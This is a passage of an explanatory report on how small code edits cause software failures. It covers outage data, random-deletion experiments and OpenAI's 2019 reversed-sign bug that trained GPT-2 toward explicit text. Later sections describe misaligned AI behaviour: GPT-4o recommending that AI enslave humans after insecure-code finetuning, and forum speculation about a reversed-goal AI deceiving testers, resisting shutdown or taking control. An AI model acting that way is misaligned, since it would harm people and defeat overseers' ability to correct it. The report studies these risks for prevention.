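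### How many outages begin with a change

Operators of large systems usually start with an outage and trace it back to its trigger. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages and new configuration triggered 31%, so changes of these two kinds triggered more than two thirds. Hardware accounted for 2%. Configuration looks at least as risky in a second source. According to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), configuration errors caused most of the 2020 cloud outages that Google and Microsoft explained in their own reports.

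Like single postmortems, these figures don't give the risk of making a change, because Google doesn't report how many releases went well. Its categories also don't distinguish a one-line edit from a complete rewrite.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports how engineers ended incidents. They rolled back a software deployment in 8.9% of cases and a configuration change in 6.3%. The share of incidents that began with a change is probably higher than the share that ended with a rollback, because engineers can also repair a bad change without undoing it. Configuration fixes ended another 13.0% of incidents, though some of those fixes only raised a limit to cope with a shortage of capacity.

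Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) report in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that about 5% of the commits that reached the live systems of Amazon's Prime Video led to an incident serious enough for a formal review. This is far more than the one in 5,000 in the example above, and close to the rate at which Lucent's one-line changes introduced any fault at all. However, the Prime Video commits were of every size. The researchers also drew their risky examples from the 40 software packages with the most incident-causing changes, and if the 5% describes those packages, it is too high for the service as a whole.

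They then trained a program to pick out the risky commits. The number of lines and files changed was a poor guide. The program scored 0.565 when it used only measures of that kind, on a scale where 1 means no missed incidents and no false alarms, and 0.809 when it used only measures of the code's structure, such as how many branches it contained and how deeply they were nested. This suggests that changing a single line in complicated code can be riskier than changing many lines in simple code, which is compatible with the Lucent finding that larger changes go wrong more often.

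Changes at Meta go through review by a colleague, automated tests, trials by employees and a canary test (the first step of a staged rollout), but some still cause severe incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical model that ranks changes by risk, using factors such as the number of files involved and how well the author knows them. The riskiest 5% of changes accounted for 18.7% of severe incidents, and the riskiest half for 84.6%. Engineers can therefore predict much of the risk, but about 15% of severe incidents came from changes ranked in the safer half.

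### Changes written with AI

Programmers increasingly have AI tools write their changes, which could alter all of these rates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that time, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

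The share of pull requests that reverted (cancelled) an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if AI had made the changes much worse. He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-written change went in, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Most of the extra fixing therefore seems to come from developers being busier.

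Reverts are a crude measure of faults, because developers can repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. The number of bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, which seems right. The figures are also weak evidence about single edits, since the typical pull request got longer and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

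Review changed much more than the revert rate did. The share of the company's pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. In a wider sample of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers were also writing fewer than half as many comments per line as in early 2024, even on changes with no detectable use of AI.

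If inspection kept Lucent's rate under 4%, less inspection should eventually lead to more faults. Automated reviewers may be compensating for the reduced inspection. It may also be too early to see an increase, because faults can take a long time to surface. In the Linux kernel, well over a third of the follow-up fixes that arrived within two years took more than six months.

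## Experiments on ordinary programs: deleting and altering lines at random

Change records can't show how much a program depends on a typical line, so researchers have a machine choose the edits. The machine copies a working program thousands of times, edits each copy in one place and runs the tests on it. This method counts the edits that failed before anyone could release them, which Lucent's records leave out.

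### Two ways to count the survivors

Call the set of all damaged copies $V$. Some of them compile ($V_c$), and some of those also pass every test ($V_T$). Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, give the two rates that researchers calculate from these sets:

$$\text{mutational robustness} = \frac{|V_T|}{|V|} \qquad\qquad \text{neutral variant rate} = \frac{|V_T|}{|V_c|}$$

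Suppose a tool deletes 1,000 lines from a program, one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next. If 400 of the resulting programs compile and 300 of those pass the tests, mutational robustness is 30% (300 of 1,000) and the neutral variant rate is 75% (300 of 400). Someone could truthfully report either that most deletions broke the program or that, among the programs that still compiled, most worked as before.

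In *A journey among Java neutral program variants*, Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment by Schulte and colleagues on six Java libraries. They produced 180,207 variants, of which 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed the tests. They compared the pass rate among variants that compiled, 23.9%, with the earlier study's 33.9% for edits to C source code. These figures aren't comparable, because the 33.9% counts variants that didn't compile as failures. Calculated the same way, the mutational robustness in the Java experiment was only 13%.

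### Random edits to 22 programs

Schulte and colleagues picked programs that differed widely in size and in how well tested they were. Fourteen were real projects, including the search tool grep and two web servers. Four came from a collection that testing researchers had refined over many years, and four were textbook sorting programs. They automatically copied, deleted or swapped single statements in the source code, then did the same with single instructions in the compiled version. They made at least 200 different variants of each program with each kind of edit.

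The edits were limited to code that at least one test ran, because an edit anywhere else would always pass. Edits that compiled to the same optimised machine code counted as one, so trivial rearrangements couldn't inflate the total.

On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The highest was 90.4%, for edits to the compiled instructions of an image-file program called tiff, but its test suite had only ten tests, which makes that figure less reliable. The results also varied somewhat with the programming language. For sorting programs with thorough tests, the average ranged from 18.6% when the source was in OCaml to 39.5% when it was in C++.

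### Deleting every line in turn

Schulte and colleagues sampled edits at random and reported the three kinds together. Petke and colleagues tested more directly what happens when one line is deleted. In ten widely used Java programs, the largest with nearly 500,000 lines, they deleted every line of selected methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), one line at a time. They chose the 2,157 methods that used the most computing time while the tests ran, fewer than 6% of the methods in these programs.

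The experiment made 33,458 single-line deletions. Depending on the program, between 15% and 41% of the damaged versions compiled, and between 12% and 38% passed all the tests that called the damaged method. The median pass rate was 17.5%. The 38% probably comes from arthas, a diagnostic tool that had the same pass rate in a parallel experiment. Only three of its methods, about 400 lines in total, qualified for the study, so the median is a better guide to what a random deletion does.

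Deleting whole statements was much safer than deleting lines. A statement is a complete instruction, which may take up part of a line or several lines. Of 24,396 statement deletions, between 31% and 90% compiled and between 22% and 82% passed, with a median of 34.5%. The difference is mostly due to grammar. A line of Java may contain only a closing brace, and deleting it leaves a block with no end, so the compiler rejects the whole file. Deleting a statement removes both braces or neither. Among versions that compiled, similar shares passed, 38% to 96% after line deletions and 37% to 92% after statement deletions.

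Deletion is also gentler than most other random edits. In a separate sample, Petke and colleagues compared four kinds:

| Random edit | Median pass rate, lines | Median pass rate, statements |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 16.5% | 30.2% |
| Swap two | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| Copy one to another place | 4.6% | 11.6% |
| Replace one with another | 1.7% | 9.6% |

A line taken from elsewhere often refers to names that don't exist in its new surroundings, whereas a deletion only removes code. Replacing a line with an unrelated one is a much cruder edit than changing one of its characters, so the bottom row is weak evidence about the effect of a typing error.

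Single statement edits of all four kinds passed 12% to 34% of the time, while sequences of five passed only 2% to 6%. The rate for five edits would be even lower if their effects were independent, since a 34% chance of surviving each edit would leave less than a 0.5% chance of surviving all five. One reason for the difference is that all five edits fell in the same method, and some methods tolerate far more edits than others. Later edits also repaired earlier ones, for example by deleting the block that an earlier edit had broken. Nearly a third of the five-edit versions that passed contained a repair of this kind.

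A program can accumulate many more edits if a machine tests it after each one and discards the edits that fail. Neutral edits are common enough that Schulte and colleagues could make 250 of them to a short sorting program this way, and it still passed its tests.

Petke and colleagues also looked for a measurement that would predict which methods tolerate edits. They tried length, the number of possible paths through the code, and the distance between the line that sets a value and the line that uses it. None predicted tolerance well, and the best, the distance measure adjusted for the method's length, had a correlation of about 0.25. When they read the code, they found that methods made of separate, unrelated steps tolerated edits better than methods in which each line depended on the one before.

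Petke and colleagues cite a study by Langdon and Petke of three programs in languages other than Java, in which up to 89% of the edited versions that compiled ran without error. That figure is well within the 38% to 96% range of neutral variant rates for Java line deletions, though running without error may be an easier standard than passing a test suite.

Harrand and colleagues, however, found rates of only 16% to 30% on the same basis. Petke and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the earlier study edited whole Java classes and theirs edited methods. Another likely cause is that Petke and colleagues ran only the tests that called the edited method directly. Half of the methods had at most one such test, and a single test misses many faults.

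### Altered loops and disturbed values

Deleting a line often stops a program from compiling, but a small alteration usually doesn't. In *Exploring the Acceptability Envelope*, Rinard, Cadar and Nguyen (2005) deliberately introduced off-by-one errors, one of the most common programming mistakes, throughout Pine, an email program with over 150,000 lines of C. They found 330 loops that counted up or down to a limit and changed each condition so that the loop ran one time too many or one too few. For example, `i < 10` became `i <= 10`.

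With all 330 errors in place, Pine crashed before its menu appeared. The researchers searched for the errors responsible and found four, each of which disabled one feature: opening mail folders, displaying messages, using most of the keyboard commands, or sending mail. The error that disabled sending was in a loop that built the list of header fields, such as the sender and recipient. The loop ran once too often and overwrote the link from the first entry to the rest, so Pine lost the list and reported that the message had no recipients. After the researchers undid these four errors, Pine could compose, send, read and forward mail with the other 326 still in place, although it showed wrong dates and stray characters throughout the text.

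Shape of Code's *Percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* reports that the researchers could still send and receive email with the 326 altered loops, but doesn't mention that they had built Pine with a special compiler. This compiler made any loop that ran past the end of a block of memory continue from the start of the block. The researchers had also switched off Pine's internal checks, which normally stop the program when something looks wrong. In an ordinary build, at least one of the 326 errors would have crashed Pine most times that code ran.

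Only 63 of the 326 errors had a chance to do damage during the trial. Adding the four harmful ones makes 67, of which about 6% disabled a feature. Rinard and colleagues got a similar result from a video player, again after removing the checks that would have halted it. Five of 54 altered loops stopped it from showing anything. With the other 49 all present at once, the picture was jittery, but the robots in the test video were still recognisable. The five harmful errors were in code that worked out how the video file was organised, and most of the others were in code that processed the images.

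The researchers concluded that safety checks make programs more brittle. A check does turn a small error into a crash, as Cloudflare's limit of 200 features did, but a program that keeps running after an error may produce wrong results. Whether that is better than crashing depends on what the program does. For example, a few stray characters are tolerable in an email but not in a payment amount.

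Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Attraction*, changed values in running programs instead of editing the code. They used ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, including a sorting program, a Sudoku solver and several that encrypt data. In each run they changed one value at one moment, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching true and false. They tried every possible moment for a fixed set of inputs, which took 2,917,701 runs, and 67.76% of the runs ended with a correct result.

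The programs tolerated changed numbers better than reversed decisions. Averaged over the ten programs, 66% of runs still gave the right answer after a number was changed, and 37% did after a true-or-false value was reversed. Results varied widely between programs. An edge detector for images gave the right answer after 94% of the changes to its numbers, but a program that computes MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, did so after only 29%. Reversing one true-or-false value in a compression program ruined the result more than 99% of the time.

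Faulty hardware causes disturbances of this sort. Shape of Code mentions a study by Cho in which over 80% of the bits flipped by radiation had no detectable effect on the program. An edited line, however, does its damage every time the program reaches it. If a loop runs a thousand times, the disturbance happens once and the bad edit takes effect a thousand times, so 67.76% is probably too high for a permanent edit of the same kind. The experiment does show that many wrong values disappear before they reach the output, for reasons covered by the theory of why edits fade.

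### The weak-test objection

One objection is that the tests missed the damage. Software testers have edited programs at random for decades in mutation testing, and when a damaged program passes, they suspect the test suite and write another test. By that reasoning, a mutational robustness of 36.8% mainly measures how poor the tests were. Even Petke and colleagues suggest that the pass rate after deletions could measure test quality, with a high rate indicating poor tests.

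Schulte and colleagues anticipated this and reply first that neutral edits occur even with good tests. The tests for the sorting programs ran every statement and every compiled instruction, yet 26.7% of edits were neutral. The figure was 29.8% for the collection from testing researchers, whose suites contain thousands of tests for fairly small programs, and 43.7% for the fourteen real projects.

For their second reply, they checked by hand the code of 35 neutral variants of bubble sort, a 34-line program that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. All 35 still sorted correctly, so a test strict enough to reject them would reject correct sorting programs. Twelve differed only in the spaces or line breaks in their output, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did some unnecessary work. Three had a redundant or equivalent condition, and two ended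 without explicitly returning a value. One edit was in code that could never run, and one removed a shortcut, which made the program slower.

In the Java replication, Harrand and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many tests ran a line and how often edits to it were neutral. The number of tests explained about 0.2% of the variation. This is a third argument against thin testing as the explanation, because thin testing would make neutral edits rarer on lines that more tests run. In one case, 422 tests ran a line that scrambled a number used as a storage key. Deleting the line changed the keys, but any key works as long as the program calculates it the same way each time, so all 422 tests passed. The only likely harm was slower searches, and the tests didn't measure speed.

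These replies show that not all neutral edits are missed faults, but some may be. The difference between 26.7% and 43.7% is large, and looser testing plausibly explains part of it, although the programs also differ in other ways. What the tests check also matters far more than how many there are. Schulte and colleagues found that about 27% of edits to bubble sort were neutral when the tests checked its output, but 84.8% were neutral when the test required only that it run without crashing. A count of the tests that run a line doesn't show whether those tests check the line's effect, so the lack of a relationship in the Java study is weaker evidence than it looks.

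The check by hand also provides only limited evidence. It found no faulty variants among 35, but the true share of faulty variants could still be as high as about 8%, and bubble sort is about as easy to test as a program can be. The twelve variants with different spacing in their output are correct by the definition of sorting, but another program that expects one number per line might reject that output. In a large system, other programs depend on many details that no specification mentions.

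Harrand and colleagues examined dozens of neutral variants of real libraries and found some that were clearly broken, in places where the tests were weak. They called these "buggy" and set them aside as uninteresting, without saying how many there were. The strength of the objection depends on that number, and none of these studies reports it for a large program.

Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of eleven programs, where the existing tests would not detect them, and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. In eight of the eleven programs, at least one variant fixed a planted bug. *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution* (Renzullo, Forrest and Moses, 2017) reports a similar result for a small dictionary program, in which several clusters of neutral variants repaired an existing defect in different ways. Neutral variants can therefore be better than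 the original, but random edits can also introduce bugs that the existing tests do not detect.

Danglot and colleagues came closest to removing the objection, because they compared every result with the full correct answer. But this check can't detect damage to code that the inputs never need, and they warn that their rates may be too high. In the MD5 program, they could cut one loop short without harm in 66% of runs, but only because every input was 100 characters long. When they tried a text of 10,000 characters, the result was wrong.

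About a fifth to a quarter of random edits to small, thoroughly tested programs therefore seem to be harmless. For large programs, the measured rates include an unknown number of edits that caused errors that went undetected.

### What a failed or passed test means

Most of the 62% to 88% of line deletions that failed produced programs that never ran, because the compiler rejected them. The others failed a test, and at a company that tests its software before release, that normally means a developer sees an error message and puts the line back. These failure rates are therefore higher than the chance that deleting a line would take a system down. An outage needs an edit that passes the tests and then fails in use, like Google's quota check.

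A test can also fail because of a minor fault. A test suite usually gives a single pass or fail result, so a program that prints a date in the wrong format fails just like one that deletes the user's files. With its dates missing, Pine would have failed a test that checked for them, but people could still have used it for email. Only four of Pine's errors removed a whole feature, and one feature's tests were enough to detect each of them.

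Apple's extra `goto fail` and Debian's missing line of encryption code passed whatever tests their developers ran. Shape of Code describes a less serious mistake in a program its author wrote to imitate an old processor, the Z80. One of the addition instructions subtracted instead, because the author had copied the subtraction code and forgotten to change the operation. The program still started an operating system and ran several applications, and the mistake was discovered only because one application sometimes behaved strangely. These runs amounted to a large test suite, and the program passed nearly all of it.

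### Why developers' deletions go better

The Lucent study found no credible evidence that small deletions caused faults, yet the median Java program failed after more than four in five single-line deletions. Lucent's method for counting faulty deletions was weak, but the two results would be compatible even if it were sound.

Developers delete lines they think the program no longer needs, and they usually remove any code that depends on those lines in the same change. A tool that deletes lines at random leaves the dependent code in place.

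The two studies also counted at different stages. Petke and colleagues report that 61% of single deletions failed to compile and 28% passed, which leaves 11% that compiled and then failed a test. Suppose a programmer made 1,000 random deletions and kept only those that passed. The compiler would reject 610 and the tests another 110, so the compiler would account for about 85% of the 720 failures. The project's change records would include only the 280 deletions that passed.

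A fault rate from change records applies only to edits like the 280 that passed the tests, so it can be low even if most random deletions fail. The deletion experiments don't measure a fault rate for those 280, because they stop once the tests pass. If 4% were faulty, as with Lucent's one-line changes, about 11 would later cause trouble. The number could well be higher for random deletions, because nobody had a reason to think those lines were safe to remove.

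All of these experiments used compiled languages, mostly C and Java. Most machine learning training code is in Python, where many of the 610 deletions would go unnoticed until the program reached the damaged part, which might be hours into training.

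## Case report: a reversed sign in OpenAI's training code, and the dispute over what it shows

In 2019, a mistake made while refactoring, or tidying, OpenAI's training code reversed a sign. The researchers were training a language model to write cheerfully, but it learned to write only sexually explicit text. The program finished without an error message. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph. A language model later swapped `break` for `continue` during the same kind of tidying.

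### Training GPT-2 on human choices

OpenAI started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights that it had trained to predict text from the web. For the cheerfulness experiment, the researchers trained it further on books so that it could continue a passage from a novel. They hired workers through the data-labelling company Scale AI, showed them passages with four possible continuations each, and asked them to pick the most positive and happy one.

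About 5,000 of these choices were enough, but training GPT-2 required scores for two million continuations. So the researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict what the workers would choose. For a passage $x$ and a continuation $y$, the reward model produces a number $r(x,y)$, which is higher for continuations the workers would probably like. The training code had GPT-2 write continuations and adjusted GPT-2's weights to raise this number.

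A high score doesn't guarantee readable text. When the researchers used an automatic judge of sentiment and trained for its score alone, the model answered a romantic passage with fragments like "easily easily easily!" To prevent this, the training code subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R = r - \beta d, \qquad d = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)$$

Here $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model would write $y$ after $x$, $\pi(y|x)$ is the same probability for the new model being trained, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model often writes something that the original almost never would, the drift $d$ is large and the reward falls. The average of $d$ over the new model's writing is called the KL divergence. Gibberish is very improbable under the original model, so the penalty keeps the text fluent.

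The workers also had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never choose it, however cheerful it was. The reward model therefore learned to give such text very low scores.

### Three versions of the objective

Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but that it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't show the faulty code. If each term had simply changed sign once, the model would have produced gibberish, and it didn't. Their account makes sense if the bug reversed the penalty and then reversed the total as well:

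$$-(r + \beta d) = -r - \beta d$$

The two reversals of the penalty cancel, so the penalty works normally and only the workers' preferences stay reversed. This is a reconstruction from one paragraph, but unlike the literal reading, it fits the result.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the original model can continue a passage in only three ways. The last three columns give the reward for a model that always writes the same continuation.

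| Continuation | Probability under original model | Workers' score $r$ | Both terms correct | Whole objective negated | Only preferences negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | about 0.999 | 2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Explicit | 0.001 | −5 | −8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | −1 | −11.4 | 11.4 | −9.4 |

When both terms have the correct sign, pleasant text scores highest. Negating the whole objective rewards the model for drifting, so gibberish scores highest, even though the workers dislike explicit text more. Negating only the preferences restores the full penalty on gibberish, and the highest score goes to fluent text that the workers hate.

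A real model spreads its probability over many continuations. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible model for the correct objective, and changing the sign of $r$ gives the best model for the faulty one:

$$\pi_{\text{correct}} \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{reversed}} \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Both formulas multiply the original model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score, so the reversed version still writes like GPT-2. The wholly negated objective has no equivalent formula. Its best solution puts all the probability on a single continuation that is as unlikely and as disliked as possible.

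The penalty may not have been strong enough to keep the model away from explicit text, even after an innocent passage. In the published cheerfulness runs, the code adjusted $\beta$ to allow a KL divergence of 10, which lets a model restrict itself to a type of text that the original would write only once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, attempts. If the faulty run used the same setting and GPT-2 wrote something explicit at least that often, the penalty left enough room for the model to write nothing else. With the whole objective negated, this adjustment would have rewarded drifting even more, because it raises $\beta$ when the model drifts too far.

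OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same work, calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was maximally bad only by the reward model's standard. A language model could write far worse things than obscene continuations of novels, but these were the worst thing mentioned in the workers' instructions.

### Why the run continued to the end

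Reversing the sign of a number gives another valid number, so checks for missing values or mismatched sizes would have found nothing. The code was raising the reward it had calculated, so a graph of that reward would presumably have climbed as it does in a normal run. The KL divergence would have looked ordinary too, since the penalty was working. Many other training faults are silent, but most make a model worse at its task, whereas this one made it good at the opposite task.

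Anyone who read a few of the continuations would have known at once that something was wrong, but the researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest giving the people who rate the text a way to stop a training run, modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. This implies that the raters saw some of the output during training but had no way to stop the run.

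In some of its experiments, OpenAI collected ratings throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. If the faulty run worked this way, the workers' rejections made the problem worse, because they helped the reward model recognise explicit text, which the reversed sign then caused to be rewarded more strongly.

In those experiments, workers also compared the new model's continuations with the original's. In a normal run they increasingly prefer the new model, but here they would have rejected it almost every time. A rule that stopped training when workers chose the new model far less than 50% of the time would probably have caught the bug even while everyone was asleep. An even simpler check, run before training starts, could calculate the final reward for one cheerful sentence and one offensive sentence and confirm that the cheerful one scores higher. The check has to use the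 final reward because the reward model itself worked correctly.

Sign errors are also easy to miss when reading. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues print for training the reward model lacks a minus sign. They call it a loss, but minimising it as printed would teach the network to give the workers' favourite the lowest score. Their experiments must have used the correct version, or the cheerful models wouldn't have worked.

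Nobody outside OpenAI knows how small the edit was. Deleting one minus sign could have caused the bug if the program used the same code for the penalty and the total, but a refactor can change hundreds of lines. The faulty part was probably tiny, but whether the whole change was a single edit is as uncertain as the claim that a `break` statement caused the AT&T collapse.

### Could the same bug be catastrophic in a more capable AI?

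In 2020 Anirandis, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, asked whether the incident should make people more worried about future AI systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. The thread's title, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, refers to an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly, such as endless suffering. The fear is that an AI with a good description of human values and one reversed sign would aim for whatever people would hate most.

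The most detailed sceptical answer probably came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Anirandis later mentioned asking Shah about such a bug in a question thread and reported a similar view from him, though that doesn't prove he wrote this answer. The sceptic argued that developers would turn the system off, as OpenAI had done, before it learned enough to stop them. For a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of the intended goal, the sceptic put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and gave no lower figure mainly out of distrust for extremely small probabilities. Such a system would most likely learn nothing, as had happened many times when the sceptic made the same mistake.

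The OpenAI incident is a poor example of developers turning a system off, because the faulty run finished before anyone noticed. That did no harm in 2019 because the model could only write text for researchers and raters. But the incident gives no evidence that developers will be watching when a system needs to be turned off.

Another commenter, who was more worried, initially put the risk at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered that estimate tenfold in response to the sceptic's argument. The commenter thought it couldn't reasonably go much lower, because the bug had already occurred in an important system at a major AI company. More care in future might reduce the risk tenfold, but wouldn't eliminate it. Prevention also seemed to take little time, perhaps an extra hour reading the code.

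The sceptic expected the bug to happen again, but without large effects. The sceptic also thought that warning machine learning researchers about it might do harm by making them dismiss concerns about AI risk as crazy. The worried commenter conceded that the warning would need some tact and that developers would probably catch the bug in time. By then the two were mostly arguing about how much attention a small risk deserves, although their estimates still differed by a factor of more than thirty.

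The precedent can't settle that disagreement. It shows that a reversed sign can produce fluent, unwanted behaviour, which many people would have doubted beforehand. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the reversals that produced only junk or the training runs that had no reversal. That count should include the sceptic's own failed runs.

Someone else in the thread argued that a reversed sign would be so terrible only if the rest of the AI were nearly perfect, because an AI with an inaccurate description of human values wouldn't reach the worst outcome by reversing it. Anirandis replied that GPT-2 had done exactly that. The reply is only partly right. GPT-2 was a weak model and its reward model had learned from a few thousand choices, so an AI evidently doesn't need to be nearly perfect to produce what its reward model rates worst. But in this case that was smut,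 and the reversed sign would have led to something much worse only if the reward model had learned to rate it lower.

Other objections concerned how people would build and test such a system. One commenter doubted that anyone would train a single network to run the world, and expected many interlocking systems instead. Another thought an AI with a reversed goal could take control only if developers had left out every check. When Anirandis asked whether a reversed AI might behave well during testing and turn on people later, the reply was that deception takes time to learn, so the bad behaviour would show first, except in an AI that already had its abilities before anyone gave it a goal.

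### Starting from a model that already knows a lot

The estimate of one in a million depends on the system starting with no knowledge. A network with random weights that is rewarded for losing at chess does not need to learn much about the game. GPT-2, however, could already write, and training only had to change what it wrote about. In the blog post, OpenAI mentions retraining "from scratch" and immediately corrects this to retraining from GPT-2.

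Developers of leading models still start reward training from a model that can already write, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Such a model has now learned far more than GPT-2 had. The reason for expecting a reversed system to fail at learning therefore no longer applies to normal practice, which removes the main support for the one-in-a-million estimate.

The sceptic had separately considered an AI that already knew a great deal about the world. If developers gave it a goal written as a program, and it followed that goal literally, a reversed sign could be catastrophic. The sceptic seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. If they did, the larger worry would be that nobody knows how to write down the right goal.

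Current training lies between these two cases, because the model acquires its knowledge first and the reward then changes it gradually. OpenAI's run used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, which makes about 2,000 rounds of training. A person or program reading a few samples every hundred rounds would have had about twenty chances to stop it. The chance to stop a run early is a better argument for the sceptical side than the failure to learn, but it depends on somebody looking, and the argument is weaker if the model has already learned to hide its behaviour.

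One experiment shows how easily training can redirect a knowledgeable model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

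The effect of the training seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. In a control experiment, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour.

This was a change to the data, not the code. The training program correctly made the model imitate the examples it received, so an engineer could read every line of it and find no fault, whereas the cause of the 2019 incident was in the code. The change was also much larger than a single edit, since it took thousands of examples. Its effect was less complete. GPT-4o still answered most questions normally, but the 2019 model wrote explicit text after every passage.

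A single edit could still change the training data. Training programs commonly read the name of their dataset from a settings file, and one wrong name there could replace thousands of good examples with bad ones. Betley and colleagues didn't test this, but their result suggests that the damage might spread beyond the subject of the wrong dataset.

### Designs that survive a reversed sign

Two years before OpenAI's bug, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed designing AI so that this type of error would be harmless. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. An AI that maximises $V$, an exact description of what people value, is only one edit away from such a design, because reversing one sign makes it minimise $V$.

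He applies different standards to different dangers. A calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is very close to one that answers −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. He also thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, but that outcomes worse than death are a much narrower target, so designers have a realistic chance of keeping well away from them.

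Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy. The AI would maximise

$$U = V + W$$

where $W$ treats some meaningless event as the worst thing that could happen. His example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If an error reversed the whole of $U$, the AI would fill the universe with such pieces of paper. That would still be a disaster, but people wouldn't suffer forever. He rejects the decoy because a capable AI would realise that the paper mattered only because of $W$, and would leave $W$ out when it designed its successor.

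Anirandis points out a simpler weakness. The decoy works only if the error reverses everything. If it reverses $V$ alone, the AI maximises $-V + W$, so it avoids the pieces of paper but still seeks the outcome that people would hate most. OpenAI's bug, the only real case anyone in the dispute could cite, was a partial reversal of this kind. It reversed the workers' preferences but left the penalty intact, so a decoy would have failed.

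Anirandis quotes a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that copes with more errors. Let $U$ range from 0 to 1, and let $X$ be some trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises the product $XU$, so it does best by making both $U$ and $X$ equal to 1. If the sign is reversed, it does best by keeping $U$ at 1 and setting $X$ to −1, so people get the same good world with one trivial difference. Reversing either factor alone is harmless for the same reason. An error inside the calculation of $U$ could still be disastrous. If the program computed $1-U$ by mistake, the AI would aim for the world where $U$ is 0.

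Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out altogether. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If people rated outcomes for it, they would give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. Reversing the goal would then make the AI seek bad outcomes, but the goal would contain no information about which were worst.

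The formula for the reversed model shows how this might have helped OpenAI. Suppose the reward model had given explicit text the same low score as gloomy text. The factor $e^{-r/\beta}$ would then have been equal for both, and the model would have written them in the same proportion to each other as the original GPT-2, which surely produced far more gloom than pornography. The bug would therefore have made the model's text mostly gloomy. The coarser label protects against a rare bug but weakens control over ordinary behaviour, because without the rule against explicit text, a correctly trained model might have written text that was cheerful and explicit.

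Leaving information out of the goal is also less effective when the model has been trained on much of the web. In the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o produced terrible opinions without being given a scale of them, presumably drawing on its earlier training. A coarse reward would still give a reversed training run less guidance towards the worst behaviour, but it can't remove what the model has already learned.

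Anirandis eventually decided that developers would probably notice a reversed sign during training and became more concerned about errors after release. An example from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, prompted this concern. In it, a programmer reverses the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but doesn't update every program that reads it. A system that is still learning from its users then starts working against its target. The system could have passed every test before release, because the setting was correct then.

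## Case reports: small changes to AI services already in use

The system in Gwern's example is still learning, but a released model can start behaving differently even if its weights never change. The weights only determine how likely each possible next piece of text is. The model's answers can change if someone edits how the ordinary serving code assigns requests to servers, which instructions it puts before the user's message, how much of the earlier conversation it passes to the model, or how it turns the probabilities into words.

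### Three faults in Claude's servers, 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, all in the software and settings around the model.

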